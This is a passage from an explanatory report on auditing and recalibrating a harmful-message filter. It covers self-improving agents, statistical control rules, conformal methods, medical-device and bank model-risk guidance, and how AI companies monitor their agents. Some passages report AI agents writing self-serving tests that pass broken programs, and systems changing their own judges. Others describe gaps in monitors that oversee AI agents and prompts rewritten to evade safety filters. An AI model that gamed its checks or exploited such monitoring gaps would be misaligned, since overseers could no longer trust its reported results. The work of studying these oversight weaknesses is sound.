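Systems that write their own tests have a similar problem. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games, along with tests for those programs. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 played worse than random play.

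Guo and colleagues then added a hidden audit that compared each new program with the current one, kept the current one if the new one was clearly worse, and told the model only whether the change was accepted. On the game Breakout, with equal numbers of proposals, the average final score rose from 7.7 to 15.4. A system that used the model's own tests to decide whether to keep the old program reached 13.9, so most of the gain in this comparison came from being able to reject a change, and 1.5 points came from the audit's independence. The hidden audit had a bigger advantage in a larger comparison, but that comparison didn't hold the number of proposals equal. The hidden audit also made mistakes, including accepting a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the true score from 17.6 to 13.8.

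A system's own tests aren't always biased in its favour. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) looked for cases in which an AI programmer misread a specification in the same way in its code and in its tests, and found none. But the programmer's tests all missed a fault the researchers had planted, which tied data to a login session instead of to the user. An independent verifier caught it.

### What 90 self-improvement studies tested

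Chen and colleagues also counted how often researchers run the audits that would reveal such problems. They searched research preprints up to 17 October 2026 and found 90 experimental studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, meaning that each system's improvements help it improve further. Of these, 54 (60%) evaluated the result on tasks that were not used to select changes. Only 20 (22%) ran the whole loop at least twice and audited the outcomes, which can show whether a gain was due to luck.

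The true shares may be lower. A language model helped to read and classify the studies, and a person classified a random sample without seeing the model's answers. In that sample the shares were 45% and 14%. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing the source of each answer, and agreed with the person in 174. The model-assisted classification had overstated the extent of independent evaluation in the studies.

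Using separate tasks for an audit also doesn't guarantee that the judge is separate. In 25 studies, the tasks were at least partly open-ended, with no simple way to verify an answer. One of these studies relied on human raters alone, four on models from another family and fifteen on a mixture of graders. The other five had no audit beyond the tasks used in development. In 14 of the 90 studies, the system changed its own judge or tests, and 8 of those reported no fixed outside reference for the changes.

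In 24 of the 114 studies in the wider sample, researchers reported gains that carried over to an audit only partly or not at all. But most studies didn't publish results that could have revealed such a gap, so the census doesn't show how often self-improvement fails.

### Making a checker more independent

An operator can reduce shared errors by hiding the filter's score from the people or models that label the audited messages. Suppose reviewers can see the score and defer to the filter's harmless rating on 30% of the harmful messages it missed. They would recognize 280 of the 400 misses, and the measured miss rate would be 280 out of 1,880, or 14.9%.

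The queue can reveal the filter's verdict even when the score is hidden. If an audit contains only passed messages, reviewers know that the filter classified all of them as harmless. Mixing in flagged messages removes this clue.

Zhou found that the order of work matters more than what the judge can see. A judge given a wrong answer and told to recompute the solution still accepted the answer 71.9% of the time. When it had to commit to its own answer first, with the wrong answer still in view, it accepted the wrong answer only 1.2% of the time. The equivalent for audits would be to have reviewers record a verdict before they learn the filter's. Zhou tested models on problems with one correct answer, so the effect could be much smaller for people judging ambiguous messages.

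A panel that produces audit labels should also exclude the filter it is judging. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) shows that comparing one judge's score with the average of all five judges, itself included, makes its deviation look 20% smaller than comparing it with the average of the other four.

Changing the question put to a checker can also help. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, found that asking one model for more votes on whether a mathematical solution was correct soon stopped helping. They instead had one step propose specific errors and another decide whether each was real and serious. Compared with voting, this sent human experts 46% fewer invalid solutions, with the same limit on how many valid ones could be wrongly rejected. A checker for messages could likewise list what might be harmful in a message and then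 investigate each possibility.

An operator can test the checker directly with a fixed reference set. For example, it can collect 100 harmful messages that the filter is known to have missed, perhaps from victims' reports, and mix them into the checker's normal work. If the checker recognizes only 60, its audits are finding roughly 60% of such misses. The operator must keep the set out of tuning, for the same reason as any reused audit set, and add new items as scams change.

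Executable checks use events that software can observe instead of judgment. For example, software can test whether a link is dangerous by opening it on an isolated computer and seeing whether it installs anything. Polite wording can mislead a language model, but it won't affect this kind of check. The check can still have blind spots of its own, as the robot's spherical boundary did, and no executable check can determine whether a message is cruel.

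### Who checks the checker

If a checker can be wrong, somebody has to check it, and then somebody has to check that person or model. Adding more checkers of the same kind doesn't solve this. Afrin and Shihab give the variance of the average error of $J$ judges, each with error variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$:

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

With the correlation of 0.391 that Kohli measured, nine judges reduce the variance to 46% of a single judge's. An unlimited number would reduce it only to 39%.

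When an agent writes both a checker and its tests, the tests can repeat the checker's mistakes. *VerifierBench* (2026) studied programs that AI agents wrote to check solutions to coding tasks. Some of these programs imposed conditions that the task didn't justify, such as requiring a fix to be in a particular place. In eight cases, the agents tested their checks only on solutions that met those conditions, so the tests passed. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the problem.

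Random rechecks require more reading at each level. If a model checks the messages that the filter in the running example passes and misses half of the harmful ones, about one in 5,000 of the messages the model clears is harmful. Experts would have to read roughly 500,000 of these to find 100 harmful ones. A fixed reference set needs only 100 known cases, but it can't include a kind of harm that nobody has recognized yet.

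Zhou describes a test that takes less work and detects whether a judge is copying the answers it is supposed to check. If a judge works out its own answer independently and accepts only matching ones, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its error rate on those problems. Zhou's judge had an error rate of about 7% when it worked alone, so its 71.9% false-acceptance rate showed that it was copying.

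The regress is easier to manage if the checker stays the same while the filter changes. A constantly tuned filter can drift towards errors that its judge misses, but an operator can measure a stable checker's weaknesses and allow for them. When the operator replaces the checker, running the old and new ones on the same reference set shows how much of any change in the miss rate comes from the replacement.

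At some point the operator has to trust a reference that nobody has checked further. A reference is safer if its failures would show up in another way. If experts and models both overlook a new scam, its victims may still report losses, and those reports don't depend on anyone having recognized the message as harmful when it arrived.

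## Rules that adjust the threshold

Even with trustworthy audit labels, somebody has to decide what to do when the measured miss rate rises. An operator can settle this in advance with a written rule that fixes when the threshold moves, by how much and within what bounds. In the running example, the rule might be:

1. The threshold moves only if an audit of 100 harmful messages shows a miss rate above 32%.
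2. It moves to the point that would bring the miss rate back to 20%, judging by the tuning sample.
3. It moves at most once a month, and never so far that the filter flags more than 8,000 messages a day. If that isn't enough, a manager decides.

When a rule adjusts the threshold, an engineer can't order another sample because the last result was awkward, or dismiss a bad month as a fluke. But the audit still has sampling error, so some bad months are flukes, and a badly designed rule will change the filter in response to them.

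### Deming's funnel

The statistician W. Edwards Deming used a funnel to show that correcting for every error can make results worse. Marbles dropped through the funnel at a target on a table scatter around the target even when the funnel stays still. If the person dropping them moves the funnel after every drop to compensate for the last error, the marbles scatter more widely.

Suppose the filter is stable, with a true miss rate of 20%. An audit of 100 harmful messages gives a reading $x_t=m_t+e_t$, where $m_t$ is the true miss rate and the sampling error $e_t$ has a standard deviation of about 4 points. After each audit, the operator moves the threshold just far enough to cancel the difference between the reading and 20%. The next true miss rate is then

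$$m_{t+1}=m_t-(x_t-20)=20-e_t$$

The last audit's sampling error has become a real error in the filter, with the opposite sign. Five audits might go like this:

| Audit | True miss rate | Reading | Correction to the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 25% | 5 points down |
| 2 | 15% | 12% | 8 points up |
| 3 | 23% | 27% | 7 points down |
| 4 | 16% | 10% | 10 points up |
| 5 | 26% | | |

By the fifth audit, the filter is letting through 120 more harmful messages a day than if the operator had left it alone. The true miss rate now varies with a standard deviation of 4 points. The next reading includes both this variation and its own sampling error, so its variance doubles from 16 to 32 and its standard deviation rises to 5.7 points.

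Smaller corrections add less random variation to the true miss rate. If the operator corrects only a fraction $g$ of each difference, the variance of the true miss rate settles at $g/(2-g)$ times the variance of the sampling error. Correcting a fifth of each difference reduces the standard deviation of the true miss rate to 1.3 points. However, smaller corrections also respond more slowly to real changes. With corrections of a fifth, about half of a real 10-point rise would remain after three corrections.

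The operator could do much worse by tuning each new version to match the miss rate measured in the last audit. Without a fixed target to correct toward, the sampling errors would accumulate, and after twelve rounds the true miss rate would have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points.

### Control limits

Factories have long dealt with this problem by leaving a process alone unless a measurement falls outside control limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the normal level. For the filter, the limits are

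$$20\%\pm3\times4\%=8\%\text{ to }32\%$$

If the miss rate stays at 20%, a reading falls outside these limits about once in 550 audits. At one audit every 25 days, that is about one false alarm every 38 years.

But with these limits, audits can also miss real changes. If the true miss rate rises to 25%, the filter lets through another 100 harmful messages a day, yet each audit has only a 4.5% chance of measuring a rate above 32%. It would take an average of 22 audits, or a year and a half, to raise an alarm, and by then about 55,000 extra harmful messages would have got through.

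The limits also depend on knowing the normal level. If the operator takes it from a single audit that happens to show 16%, the limits become 5% to 27%. Audits of a filter with a true miss rate of 20% would then exceed the upper limit about once in 29 times. The operator should therefore average several audits before setting the limits.

### Cumulative sums

Control limits judge each audit separately, so they ignore a run of readings that are all slightly high. A cumulative-sum test adds them up. To look for a rise above 20%, the operator can start with $C_0=0$ and update the sum after each audit:

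$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+x_t-22)$$

The alarm goes off when $C_t$ exceeds 20. Subtracting 22 instead of 20 makes the sum tend to fall back to zero while the filter is stable, and taking the maximum stops a good year from hiding a later decline.

Suppose six audits show 24%, 26%, 23%, 27%, 25% and 29%. All are below the 32% limit, but the cumulative sum rises from 2 to 6, 7, 12, 15 and then 22, which triggers an alarm at the sixth audit. The table compares the average number of audits before an alarm. The figures for the cumulative sum are approximate.

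| True miss rate | Single reading above 32% | Cumulative sum above 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 650 | 750 |
| 25% | 22 | 7 |
| 30% | 3.5 | 3 |
| 40% | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The cumulative sum detects the rise to 25% in about six months instead of eighteen, without causing more false alarms. A single reading detects a sudden jump to 40% sooner, so an operator could use both tests and accept slightly more false alarms.

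Neither test gives a good estimate of how far to move the threshold. Because of regression to the mean, the readings that set off an alarm usually exaggerate the rise. A better rule would require a fresh audit after an alarm and base the size of the correction on that audit.

Moving the threshold may also be the wrong remedy. In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) describe a process in medicine where a quality assurance team looks for the cause of an alarm before choosing a correction. They also warn that an algorithm can change the outcomes used to judge it. If doctors arrange follow-up visits for patients with a high predicted risk of returning to hospital, some of those patients stay well because of the visits. The predictions then look like false alarms, and a control chart can show a decline in the algorithm's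 performance when there was none.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Some rules adjust the threshold after every labelled item. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced one such rule, adaptive conformal inference, which makes a very small correction each time. Gibbs and Candès designed it for prediction sets, which are ranges or lists of possible answers that should contain the true one a chosen share of the time.

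Applied to a filter, the method would set the threshold so that a share $\alpha_t$ of known harmful messages score below it. After each new harmful message, it updates that share:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the filter missed the message and 0 if it caught it, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a 20% target and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.4 percentage points and each catch raises it by 0.1. These changes cancel out when the filter catches four messages for every one it misses.

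Gibbs and Candès proved a limit on how far the recorded error rate after $T$ items, written $R_T$ here, can be from the target:

$$|R_T-\alpha|\;\le\;\frac1T\left(1+\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)}{\gamma}\right)$$

This holds however the data change, even if an adversary chooses them. The proof relies on $\alpha_t$ staying in or near the range from 0 to 1. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the filter flags everything, so it can't miss anything and $\alpha_t$ has to rise. If $\alpha_t$ goes above 1, the filter flags nothing and $\alpha_t$ has to fall. Since $\alpha_t$ is its starting value plus all the corrections, the corrections must nearly cancel out, which is possible only if the average error is close to the target.

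They tested the method on daily stock volatility with a target of 90% coverage. A fixed version, without the updates, failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version's coverage stayed about as close to 90% as independent random draws would. Their main chart shows four stocks chosen because the fixed version clearly failed on them, but the adaptive version also performed well on the other eight.

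The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a filter could meet a 20% miss-rate target by catching every other kind of harm and missing every fake invoice. The guarantee also holds for a filter whose scores are random numbers, which would have to flag about 80% of harmless messages to meet that target. The method still reacts to chance. With a step size of 0.005 and a stable filter, the true miss rate would vary with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Gibbs and Candès acknowledge that a larger step adapts faster but makes the threshold less stable.

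### Labels that never arrive

To apply the update, the operator has to know whether the filter missed each harmful message. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) points out that the guarantee depends only on the sequence of recorded successes and failures. If that sequence is incomplete, the recorded error rate may not match the real one.

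If the operator of the message filter applies the rule using only labels from flagged messages, the rule receives every catch and no misses, so $\alpha_t$ only rises. By the end of the first day, after 2,000 harmful messages, the filter would be missing about 89% of them, but its recorded miss rate would be zero.

A random audit of all traffic avoids this, but it yields only about four harmful messages a day. With a starting value of 20%, the bound is $161/T$, so the operator would need about 8,050 labelled harmful messages, or five and a half years of auditing, to guarantee that the recorded average is within 2 points of the target.

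Some versions need fewer labels. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) considers a search system whose user can identify the right document only if it is in the results, and assumes that the data don't drift. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) drops that assumption and allows an adversary who reacts to the system's earlier choices. But the feedback in that setting still shows when the right answer was missing. A message filter gets no such feedback, because a harmful message that gets through looks the same in its records as a harmless one.

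*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) addresses this harder case. For each item, the method either makes a prediction and receives no feedback, or requests the label and makes no prediction. It requests labels at random, so the labelled items can represent the rest. Each label shows how every candidate threshold would have performed on that item, and the method gradually favours thresholds that produce small prediction sets containing the right answer.

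For $T$ items and $|M|$ candidate thresholds, it asks for an expected share $T^{-1/3}$ of the labels and guarantees an expected coverage of at least

$$\beta-\frac{2\sqrt{\ln|M|}+1}{T^{1/3}}$$

where the operator chooses $\beta$. They tested it on 8,584 ordinary prompts and 6,404 prompts rewritten to evade a safety filter, with a classifier that had to choose between "safe" and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier's accuracy was 79% on the ordinary prompts and 59% on the rewritten ones. The method used labels for about 5% of prompts. Adaptive conformal inference, which received every label, produced smaller prediction sets at the same coverage, but Skalse and colleagues found the difference surprisingly small.

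With 32 thresholds and 8,584 prompts, the formal guarantee allows coverage to fall 23 points below $\beta$. For a million messages, the allowance shrinks to about 5 points but requires 10,000 labels. Coverage also counts all messages equally, so, like overall accuracy, it is a poor measure of misses when harm is rare. Large prediction sets are also hard to act on. In one test on the rewritten prompts, the sets contained three of the 14 categories on average, and a set that includes both "safe" and a kind of risk doesn't determine whether to block a prompt.

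### Bio-creep

A rule can also determine whether a new version of the filter is accepted. If it allows any version that is about as good as the current one, small losses can add up, as they could in Regime-Conditional Verification. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which each new drug may be slightly worse than the last.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the problem for diagnostic software. They called an update acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one of them improved. They then simulated a developer whose updates each lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. Each update meets this definition, but every two consecutive updates lower both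 measures by 1.25 points. More test data wouldn't help, because a perfectly accurate test would also approve each update.

They compared several approval policies in this simulation and in another where the proposed versions alternately got better and worse. Sensitivity and specificity were nearly equal throughout, so the table gives only the final sensitivity.

| Policy | What a new version has to match | Steady decline | Ups and downs |
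|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Nothing | no better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Reset | The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | Every approved version | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Reset allowed bio-creep in the first simulation. It approved about nine updates, and the software's sensitivity fell by 7 points. Baseline prevented bio-creep there but did poorly in the second simulation, because once the software had become much better than the original, a new version could lose most of that improvement and still pass.

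The last two policies, BAC and BABR, did well in both. BAC ("bad approval count") limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving time window. Each test uses part of an error budget, and that part becomes available again when the test leaves the window. BABR also gives developers more budget when they prove that a version is better than the previous benchmark. Both policies test a version only on data collected after the developer submitted it, so the developer can't have fitted it to the test. REUSE keeps using the same items, so it has to require more evidence after each acceptance.

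Cautious approval policies delayed good updates. In a simulation where the developer retrained a model on growing amounts of data, all the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95%. But average sensitivity over the whole run was 92% under the policy that approved every update immediately and 83% under BAC.

The policies also assume that a version that is better now will stay better. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of versions change over time, BAC approved updates that were only temporarily better and ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% without any updates. They also acknowledge that BAC and BABR can't control errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. One solution they suggest is for experts to review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving quick changes in between.

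Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, offers a partial solution for drifting data. The software may decline to predict, which counts as a fixed loss, and the approval policy learns from recent results how cautious to be. If the drift at each step is limited, the average loss can't exceed the loss for declining plus a chosen margin. For a message filter, declining would mean sending a message to a human reviewer. If that counts as a tenth of an error and the margin is 0.02, the average loss stays at or below 0.12. The method needs a fresh random batch of labelled cases each period, and a filter that declined too often would overwhelm its reviewers.

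### Predetermined change control plans

US regulators use rules of this kind for medical devices. Normally a manufacturer needs a new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can authorize a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new authorization.

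The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain for devices that use AI. The manufacturer describes each planned change, how it will develop and test the change, and the benefits and risks. The plan should state what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data or signs of drift, and set the acceptance criteria in advance. The agency will consider plans in which software installs updates automatically, and suggests limiting how much these updates can change the software.

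The recommendations for test data are close to what a filter's acceptance test needs:

- The test data must be separate from the data used for training and tuning, and should generally come from different sites.
- The manufacturer should have no access to the test data for development.
- A manufacturer that plans to use the same test data several times should explain how it will avoid learning too much about them.
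- Tests should compare the new version with both the original device and the last modified version.
- If a change fails the test and the failure can't be resolved, the manufacturer should record the failure and not make the change.

The concern about repeated use reflects the agency's own research. FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly retrained five kinds of model and tested them on the same small dataset. Measured performance rose well above true performance. Thresholdout, the algorithm for reusing a holdout set, reduced this bias but made the estimates less certain.

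Comparing each version with both the original and the last one prevents the failure of Reset in the steady decline, but a device could still lose its improvements. Suppose the permitted loss is 5 points, and a device's recall starts at 70%, rises to 80%, and then falls 2 points with each update. Recall could return to 70% or slightly lower with every update passing both comparisons. Comparing each version with the best one so far would prevent this. The law does prevent creep from one product to the next, because a competitor that seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one must use the version from before any changes made under the plan.

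The provision for failed tests also leaves the manufacturer some discretion, because it may test again if it finds that the cause of a failure was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable when a server crashes during a test, but the manufacturer can often find some fault with a disappointing test if it looks hard enough.

The FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025 (on the 18th, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025)). A summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists the same main elements, including test sets that developers can't access, triggers for retraining, controls on overfitting, and acceptance criteria. The guidance isn't legally binding, though a manufacturer that departs from an authorized plan may need a new authorization. The guidance doesn't apply to message filters, but their operators could write similar plans.

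### Which data must stay outside the rule

Under all these rules, audit results change the filter, and the changed filter produces the next audit results. This loop alone does not bias the estimates because, as with test-then-train, an audit of fresh random messages fairly measures whichever version of the filter was in service.

The objection is stronger when applied to the average of many audits. Consider the operator who fully corrects for every reading. Each reading equals 20% plus the current sampling error minus the previous one, so when the operator averages them, almost all the errors cancel:

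$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t=20+\frac{e_T}{T}$$

After twelve audits, the average reading would be 20% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, compared with 1.1 points for the true miss rate averaged over the same period. The operator could report a year of results that average almost exactly the target, but the rule would have produced that average for nearly any filter. Adaptive conformal inference gets its guarantee from the same arithmetic, so a recorded error rate close to its target is not evidence that the filter is good.

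Wrong labels make this worse. Suppose a checker shares some of the filter's blind spots and measures a miss rate of 13% when the true rate is 20%. A rule with a 20% target would raise the threshold, letting more harmful messages through, until the measured rate reached 20%. The records would then show the filter meeting its target, even though its true miss rate had risen above 20%.

The operator therefore needs some audit labels that never influence the threshold. It could randomly assign half of the audited messages to the rule and keep the other half for reporting. In the running example, the reporting half would contain about 730 harmful messages a year, enough to estimate the year's average miss rate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Ideally a different checker would label the reporting half, since the same checker would make the same kinds of mistakes in both. Once the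 operator has published the estimate, engineers can use the labels for tuning.

The operator should also track the number of false alarms. If the filter gets worse, a rule that holds the measured miss rate at 20% will make it flag more harmless messages. The rule at the start of this section therefore limits flagged messages to 8,000 a day. Reaching that limit would show that moving the threshold is no longer enough.

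Finally, a rule shouldn't be able to switch off the audit. In *MLDEMON*, Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022) study when to pay experts for labels, using content moderation as an example. They prove that if an operator requests labels only when software detects unusual traffic, there is no useful limit on how wrong the operator's accuracy estimate can become. The alarm in Regime-Conditional Verification has this weakness. The method in *MLDEMON* requests labels more often when the traffic looks unusual but never stops requesting them. On eight data streams, including one of spam email, it gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than a fixed schedule or labelling only after an alarm.

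This advantage depends on drift being fairly gradual and the warning signs being informative. Skalse and colleagues prove that against a worst-case sequence of items, varying the rate of label requests can't improve on the guarantees of a fixed rate. An operator mainly concerned about attackers should therefore keep a constant random audit and add any labels prompted by warning signs to it.

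## Chains of human approval

The threshold rule for the message filter applies up to 8,000 flagged messages a day, and beyond that a manager decides. Some operators leave every recalibration to people. In a chain of human approval, different people label the audit, propose a change, approve it, and reverse it if it goes wrong. They can consider things that no rule covers, such as a holiday rush, but they trust software too much, overlook rare cases and disagree about borderline ones.

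### One threshold change, step by step

Suppose the filter flags messages that score above 0.80, and an audit of 100 harmful messages shows that it missed 28. An engineer wants to lower the threshold to 0.75. The change might pass through these people:

| Person | What they see | What they sign |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers | Messages and the written definition of harm, but no scores | Each label |
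| Audit lead | The labels and the filter's logged verdicts | The miss rate and its margin of error |
| Engineer | The tuning sample, complaints and retired audit labels | The proposal, with its reasons and expected effects |
| Approver | The proposal, the acceptance test and the cost of extra reviews | Acceptance or rejection, with reasons |
| Duty operator | Live counts of flagged messages and appeals | The release, and any reversal |

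The audit lead runs the acceptance test on 100 fresh harmful messages. The filter misses 27 of them at a threshold of 0.80 and 18 at 0.75. A lower threshold can't miss anything a higher one caught, so the new version was certain to catch at least as many. The approver needs to know how much better it is and what drawbacks it has.

Catching nine more of every 100 harmful messages means catching about 180 more a day, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84 to 328. The added review work is easier to measure, because extra flags can be counted without labels. If the logs contain 2,400 messages a day scoring between 0.75 and 0.80, and each takes 30 seconds to review, the change adds 20 hours of work a day. The approver has to decide whether stopping about 180 more harmful messages a day justifies that extra work.

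If the approver accepts the new threshold, the duty operator releases it. The operator can also go back to 0.80 without approval, for instance if daily flags exceed 8,000, but must record the reason. The operator shouldn't choose any other threshold without approval, because that would be a new, untested change.

The operator should keep a log of the exact versions of the filter, the method and date of each sample, the labels from before anyone settled disagreements, the approver's reasons, and the times of release and reversal. The log also needs to include every failed test, so the approver knows how many attempts came before a pass.

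Outside assessors could use similar records to check the monitors that AI companies run on their own agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests examining incident logs, how quickly reviewers see flagged cases, and how many flags software discards before anyone reads them.

### Effective challenge in banks

US bank regulators issued detailed guidance on this kind of chain in April 2011. *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7, came from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and covered the models banks use for purposes such as lending and measuring risk. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get it changed. Validators were generally to be people who had not built or used the model and had no stake in whether it passed.

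Under SR 11-7, regulators also expected banks to validate material changes, including recalibration, and to test models on outcomes from a period not used in development. After adjusting a model, a bank was to compare the original and adjusted versions against the same real outcomes, which is very close to an acceptance test for a filter. If the adjusted version did no better, it probably needed more work before replacing the original.

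On 17 April 2026, regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge, which requires expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to bring about changes. When a model's performance departs meaningfully from expectations, banks "generally consider" whether to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop it. The timing of validation depends partly on how often and how much a model changes. But the section on comparing predictions with outcomes no longer includes a side-by-side test of the old and adjusted models. A bank could reasonably conclude that lowering a threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 doesn't need a new validation.

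The agencies also now hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". They have a point, since putting a validator in a separate department doesn't help if the validator doesn't understand the model. But an outsider can check an organization chart much more easily than the rigor of a review, so the operator of a filter would do better to keep the older, stricter separation. The new guidance still warns about conflicting incentives between developers and validators, and it gives internal auditors the separate job of checking whether the validation process works, not repeating the validation.

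The guidance has less force than its predecessor might suggest. The Federal Reserve states that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the 2011 text set no size limit, according to the consultancy Management Solutions (2026). It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would cover a conventional fraud classifier but not a filter built on a language model. The regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

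A bank can have independent reviewers and still approve a bad change. In January 2012, a JPMorgan trading unit exceeded its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much it might lose on a bad day. The unit had developed a new model for this estimate, and the bank's model reviewers approved it at the end of the month. Measured risk immediately fell by about half. In a January 2013 report, the bank's task force found that the reviewers had required only limited back-testing and may have rushed because of pressure from the unit. A spreadsheet also divided by a sum instead of the intended average, which probably made the risk look smaller.

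JPMorgan returned to the old model in May 2012. The trades eventually lost about $6 billion. The new model had made the unit appear to be within its limit while its risk grew, though it didn't cause the losses. The people who had exceeded the limit had built the new model, and the reviewers who should have challenged it didn't test it hard enough.

### Who reads the alerts at AI companies

AI companies monitor their own models at work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four successive automated layers that come before human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

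People therefore read very little of what the agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) infers from OpenAI's reporting that the company escalates between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' sessions for review. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. A second automated stage removes false positives and the company's AI control researchers read the rest, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post about the company's report.

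Reading the 50 most worrying transcripts is a sensible way to find incidents, but it can't measure the monitors' errors because software chose them all. Suppose staff also read 300 randomly chosen flags that the second stage had discarded, and found nothing serious. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the discarded flags, or about 1,000 a week, could still be serious. Reading those 300 would take six times as much reading as people do now in a week, and staff would still learn nothing about transcripts that the monitors never flagged.

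Anthropic used a similar approach to review 133 million contractor chats that had run with its bioweapon filters off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a model screened the chats and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Because they sampled only 30 of the test transcripts, up to about 10% of that group could still be concerning.

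It is less clear whether reviewed alerts change the monitors. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic, tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks under the heading "How we're evaluating and improving our monitoring system". But the review figures from OpenAI and Anthropic don't show whether engineers count each case toward the measured error rate before using it to tune the monitor, who approves changes to a monitor's threshold, or whether anyone outside the monitoring team can block those changes.

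### Deference to automated advice

People who check software often agree with it, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms using suggestions they thought came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions, making the first ten correct and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
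|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped the radiologists, but even the most experienced group misgraded more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. They had good reason to trust the advice, which had been right in every practice case. Reviewers have even more reason to trust a filter that is usually right, which makes them less likely to notice its few errors.

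Showing labellers the filter's score brings back the circularity that the chain was meant to remove. Of the 2,400 messages a day that score between 0.75 and 0.80, 180 are harmful and 2,220 are harmless. Suppose labellers adopt the displayed verdict 30% of the time and otherwise label correctly.

The new threshold flags some messages that the old one passed, and 180 of them are harmful. If labelers see the old filter's verdict, which marks all of these messages as harmless, they identify only 126 of the 180, so the new threshold seems to catch 126 more harmful messages. If they see the new filter's verdict, which marks all of them as harmful, they identify all 180 but also label 666 harmless messages as harmful, so the same change seems to catch 846 more.

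The apparent benefit is nearly seven times as large in one case as in the other, and the only difference is which score the approver saw. Even a completely independent approver would still be judging the filter by the score the filter produced.

Labelling without scores prevents this in an audit. In daily work, though, reviewers often need scores to decide which messages to read first. Their labels are still useful for tuning, but the operator shouldn't use them to measure the filter.

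Approvers can also defer to advice, particularly if each proposal comes with a recommendation written by software. It would help if they wrote down, before opening the test results, how large an improvement they required.

### Rare targets

People also miss more of what they are looking for when they rarely find it. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and they missed 12%. Knowing they were in a study may also have made them more alert, but the difference is large.

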